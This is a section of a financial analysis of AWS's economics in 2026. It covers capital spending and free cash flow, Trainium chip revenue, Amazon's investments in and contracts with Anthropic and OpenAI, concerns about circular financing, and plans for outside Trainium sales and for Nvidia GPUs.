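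## Who pays for this, and who depends on whom?

The money AWS gives its partners is small compared with what Amazon spends on data centers. Amazon expects to make about $220 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, and it pays for the buildings and chips years before rent from customers covers their cost. It is counting on customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon invests in both companies, sells their models, rents them its chips and now competes with them through Ergo.

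### What AWS earns and what Amazon spends

Amazon (2026) reported on October 29 that AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39.3 percent more than a year earlier. Four such quarters make $184 billion, so CRN's figure for the size of AWS is annualized sales. Growth sped up during the year, from 28 percent in the first quarter (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026) to 37 percent in the second. AWS's operating income in the third quarter was $17.8 billion, or 39 cents per dollar of sales.

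Amazon still spent more cash than it took in. Its capital spending was $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and it plans to spend 72 percent more in 2026. The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for AWS. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

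AWS can be very profitable while Amazon runs short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. If Amazon buys a server for $1 million and expects to use it for five years, its profit falls by $200,000 a year, but the whole million leaves the bank at once. *Free cash flow* is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment. For the twelve months to September, Amazon's was

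$168.3 billion − $210.7 billion = −$42.4 billion,

compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier.

Jassy says the customers are already there. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) puts AWS's backlog, the work customers have ordered but AWS hasn't yet delivered, at $578 billion. That is about three years of sales at the current rate.

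Amazon's shares fell 5 percent at first in after-hours trading and were down 7 percent at one point. This was partly because of the cash outflow, but Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, also mentions weak advertising sales and a disappointing profit forecast for the holidays.

AI made up about a tenth of AWS's sales when Amazon last gave a figure. In his case for the spending (Amazon, 2026), Jassy put AWS's AI revenue in the first quarter at an annual rate of over $15 billion. The share has probably risen since. But Amazon is paying for AI data centers largely with money from retail and older cloud services, and those businesses will have to cover the cost if demand for AI disappoints.

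### What does the chip revenue include?

Amazon's chip business passed an annual rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 金融界 reports. Amazon doesn't sell its chips outside AWS yet, so the money must come mainly from customers who rent servers or use services that run on the chips.

The figure also covers all three chip lines: Amazon (2026) said the total included Graviton, Trainium and Nitro when the business passed $20 billion in the first quarter. That total was larger than AWS's entire AI revenue in the same quarter, so a good part of it was presumably for ordinary computing on Graviton.

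Amazon doesn't appear to have explained how it calculates the total. Nitro is the hardest case, because customers rent a whole server that contains a Nitro card, and Amazon has to decide how much of the rent to credit to the card. It is also unclear whether the total includes chips that Amazon's own shops and warehouses use.

MarketBeat's summary of the first-quarter call says the chip business would be worth about $50 billion a year in revenue if it stood alone. A chipmaker records the full price when it sells a chip, while AWS records rent month by month, which may explain much of the difference between $20 billion and $50 billion. Neither number can fairly be compared with Nvidia's revenue, because the $20 billion includes electricity, buildings and other things that Nvidia doesn't sell, and the $50 billion is based on hypothetical prices.

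### The contracts and the stakes

Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, even if it doesn't use the capacity. That averages $11 billion a year, or 6 percent of AWS's current sales. In return it can get up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon says the deal covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 30, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites Amazon's quarterly filing for the breakdown. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It bought $10 billion of nonvoting shares in the second quarter of 2026 and may invest up to $15 billion more.

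Amazon has little formal power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Any influence Amazon has comes from its chips and sales channel.

Amazon has a stake in OpenAI too. The two companies announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion, starting with $15 billion, with the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an earlier $38 billion contract with AWS. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* had called the earlier contract "a pretty small deal" for OpenAI, which had promised $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft.

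The table compares Amazon's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI hasn't gone public, so its results come from press reports. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss, and *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $18 billion by June 2026; up to $15 billion more | $15 billion at first; up to $50 billion in all |
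| Commitment to AWS | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years |
| Trainium capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |

If AWS's $578 billion backlog includes both commitments in full, these two customers account for as much as 43 percent of it. The backlog is then a weaker sign of broad demand than its size suggests.

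### Seller, supplier, shareholder and rival

Suppose an insurer uses Claude on Bedrock to check claims. The insurer pays AWS, which presumably keeps part of the price and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic then returns some of that money to AWS by paying to use Trainium chips. If Anthropic's shares rise because it has more customers, Amazon also gains as a shareholder.

If the insurer switches to Ergo, AWS no longer has to share the insurer's payments with anyone, but Anthropic loses a customer and Amazon's stake may be worth a little less. 金融界 reports that AWS is also testing a feature, in limited preview, that routes difficult requests to expensive models and easy ones to cheap models. If Ergo is among the cheap ones, AWS will decide how much business goes to its own model and how much to companies Amazon partly owns, so customers have reason to ask how the feature routes requests.

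Jassy told investors that within two or three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95 percent of workloads, and that most companies will use several. If he is right, AWS should sell every good model alongside its own. In the months before re:Invent, it added GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna to Bedrock, along with two cybersecurity models from OpenAI and the latest Claude models. Continuum also uses GPT-6 Cyber, among other models, so AWS is OpenAI's customer as well as its reseller.

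Anthropic depends heavily on cloud providers for revenue. Their marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48 percent of its revenue, up from 11 percent in 2023. Only part of that came through AWS, because Google and Microsoft also sell Claude. In its filing, Anthropic also describes all three companies as competitors.

### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics of AI financing worry that a company can create its own demand by investing in a customer that then buys its products. PitchBook (2026) points out that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest revenue counterparties. Here is what could happen to one invested dollar:

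1. Amazon buys a dollar's worth of Anthropic's shares.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to AWS for Trainium time.
3. AWS records a dollar of sales. At its third-quarter margin, providing the service costs 61 cents, which leaves 39 cents of operating profit.
4. Amazon has its dollar back, less the 61 cents, and owns the shares.

In this example, AWS's revenue has grown by a dollar without any outside customer paying. If the shares keep their value, Amazon has made a good investment, but if they become worthless, it has given away computing that cost it 61 cents. Amazon's accounts will eventually show the dollar lost on the shares under investments, while the 39 cents of profit stays in AWS's results.

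So the charge describes something that can happen, but it could explain at most about a fifth of AWS's growth. AWS's quarterly sales rose by about $13 billion in a year, or $52 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic would account for a fifth of that increase only if it spent all of the $10 billion it received in the second quarter of 2026 on AWS within a year, and it also has salaries and other cloud providers to pay.

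Anthropic's customers pay for most of its costs. Its sales were $17.0 billion in one quarter, almost as much as the $18 billion Amazon had invested in three years. Sales plus the operating loss put its costs for the quarter at about $17.5 billion, so customers covered 97 percent of them. Even if Amazon invests the remaining $15 billion, its total of $33 billion would be 30 percent of what Anthropic has promised AWS.

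The reply is much weaker for OpenAI. It had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion, so its customers covered only around 43 percent of its costs. Some of those costs, such as shares given to employees, may not have required cash, but investors, including Amazon, must still provide a large part of what OpenAI pays its suppliers.

Customers' money can also come from investors, since some of Anthropic's customers are startups that depend on venture capital. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, which rose nearly sevenfold in a year, is better evidence of outside demand because most of those companies have nothing to do with Amazon's investments. Amazon hasn't given the dollar amount, which would be stronger evidence against the charge than the backlog is.

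### What each side could lose

OpenAI gave investors reason to consider this question in the week of re:Invent. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) connects the slowdown to the new model's poor reception. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it planned at the start of the year, and has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

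On December 4, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent and the Nasdaq index fell 2.4 percent, according to 卓 and 陈 (2026), in *“钱”途未卜？*. They also attribute the fall to a Senate hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive faced hostile questions, so OpenAI's news can't explain all of it. OpenAI replied that its advertising business is growing quickly and that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity. Some of its cybersecurity sales would go through Bedrock.

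OpenAI is due to start using its 2 gigawatts of Trainium in 2027, and AWS has to order chips and prepare buildings well before that. If OpenAI then couldn't pay, AWS would be left with equipment it had bought for OpenAI, and Amazon's shares in OpenAI would also lose value.

Anthropic might take some of the spare capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss. Since Anthropic pays extra for capacity at short notice, it would probably welcome more Trainium. AWS is therefore fairly well protected if one laboratory loses customers to the other, but much less so if customers spend less on AI altogether.

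Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026 lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of these commitments is subject to conditions or can be terminated, and that some payments run until 2045.

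$895.4 billion spread evenly over 19 years would be about $47 billion a year, or 70 percent of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. The payments are unlikely to be even, and Anthropic is growing, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its growth has slowed. The AWS contract looks affordable by comparison. But if Anthropic ran into financial trouble, AWS would be only one of many creditors, and the guaranteed minimum would be worth little if Anthropic couldn't pay it.

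Besides Anthropic's payments for computing, Amazon would lose the customer that has done the most to show that Trainium works. Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon's reported profit would also suffer. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports $53.4 billion of non-operating income in Amazon's second-quarter results, mostly from investments. That is almost twice the $27.5 billion Amazon earned from operations, and a fall in Anthropic's value could produce a loss in the same way.

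The laboratories depend on AWS too. If AWS delivered Trainium4 late, Anthropic might have to rent more expensive short-term capacity again. It could turn to Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, with which it also has contracts, but moving a model to another kind of chip takes engineering work, and those companies may have no spare capacity.

### Why sell Trainium to outsiders?

Jassy said on the October call that customers keep asking for Trainium outside AWS, and that Amazon intends to offer it there at the end of 2027. Xie and colleagues understood him to mean Trainium3. AWS expects Trainium4 to be in production by then, so it may sell the older chip to outside buyers and keep the newer one for its own customers.

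In December 2025, Amazon moved Annapurna Labs into a new organization under DeSantis, who reports to Jassy, not Garman. Xie and colleagues say Annapurna now has a separate profit and loss account. That makes AWS something like Annapurna's biggest customer and gives DeSantis a reason to look for others. Garman may be less keen, because he can't rent out chips that go to outsiders.

The main argument for selling Amazon's chips is that other chipmakers charge far more than their chips cost to make. Suppose a rival's chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000. Amazon could sell a similar chip for $10,000, half the rival's price, and still keep $5,000. Trainium3's good results per dollar support this argument, though they reflect Amazon's costs, not a selling price. Outside buyers would also make the chip business less dependent on two AI laboratories.

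Supply is a serious obstacle to outside sales. MarketBeat's summary describes Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed by the spring. Amazon relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, and *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links the decision on outside sales to TSMC's capacity. Jassy also complained about the high price of memory. Unless Amazon can get more manufacturing capacity and memory, outside sales will mostly move chips from one customer to another.

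A buyer would also lose much of what makes Trainium convenient on AWS. Trainium's software is still less mature than Nvidia's. A company that owns its chips needs a support contract or its own staff to fix problems that AWS's engineers can fix in AWS data centers.

Rival cloud providers have the money and the data centers to buy and run Amazon's chips, but they could use these cheaper chips to undercut AWS. Amazon would also lose the other sales that come with a rental if buyers installed the chips elsewhere. Customers who run a model on AWS also pay for storage, databases and ordinary processors there, which Jassy calls a flywheel.

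The most sensible first buyers are probably companies that already use Trainium on AWS and have their own data centers. Their software already runs on Trainium, and AWS knows what they need. Starting with a few of them would let Amazon test the price without committing to supply the whole market.

### Two million more Nvidia GPUs

Garman said in his keynote that AWS plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, Haranas reported. In the spring, Amazon announced a plan for more than a million, starting in 2026. It isn't clear whether the new figure includes any of those.

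AWS can carry out the plan without giving up on Trainium. Jassy said Amazon installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, which comes to 2.25 million a year. At that pace, a million Nvidia GPUs a year would be about 44 percent of the total. Over half of the more than 2.1 million AI chips Amazon installed in the year to the spring were Trainium, so the mix would hardly change.

Supplying GPUs to keep customers happy is expensive. If all 2 million GPUs were Vera Rubin chips, at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $3.61 an hour each, they would cost about $63 billion a year once they were running, and much of that would go to Nvidia. Jassy says AWS gets a structural cost advantage from using its own chips, which it loses whenever a customer insists on a GPU.

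By the end of 2027, Amazon would be both one of Nvidia's largest customers and a direct competitor for chip sales, so each has reason to be careful. Nvidia could favor other buyers when GPUs are scarce, but it would be turning away a very large order. Amazon can use Trainium to bargain for lower prices from Nvidia, but only for work that its customers are willing to move to it.

An outside buyer might reasonably ask why AWS needs 2 million GPUs if Trainium is such good value. AWS can answer that its customers choose the chips, and that many of them have software written for Nvidia's, as the buyer may well have too.
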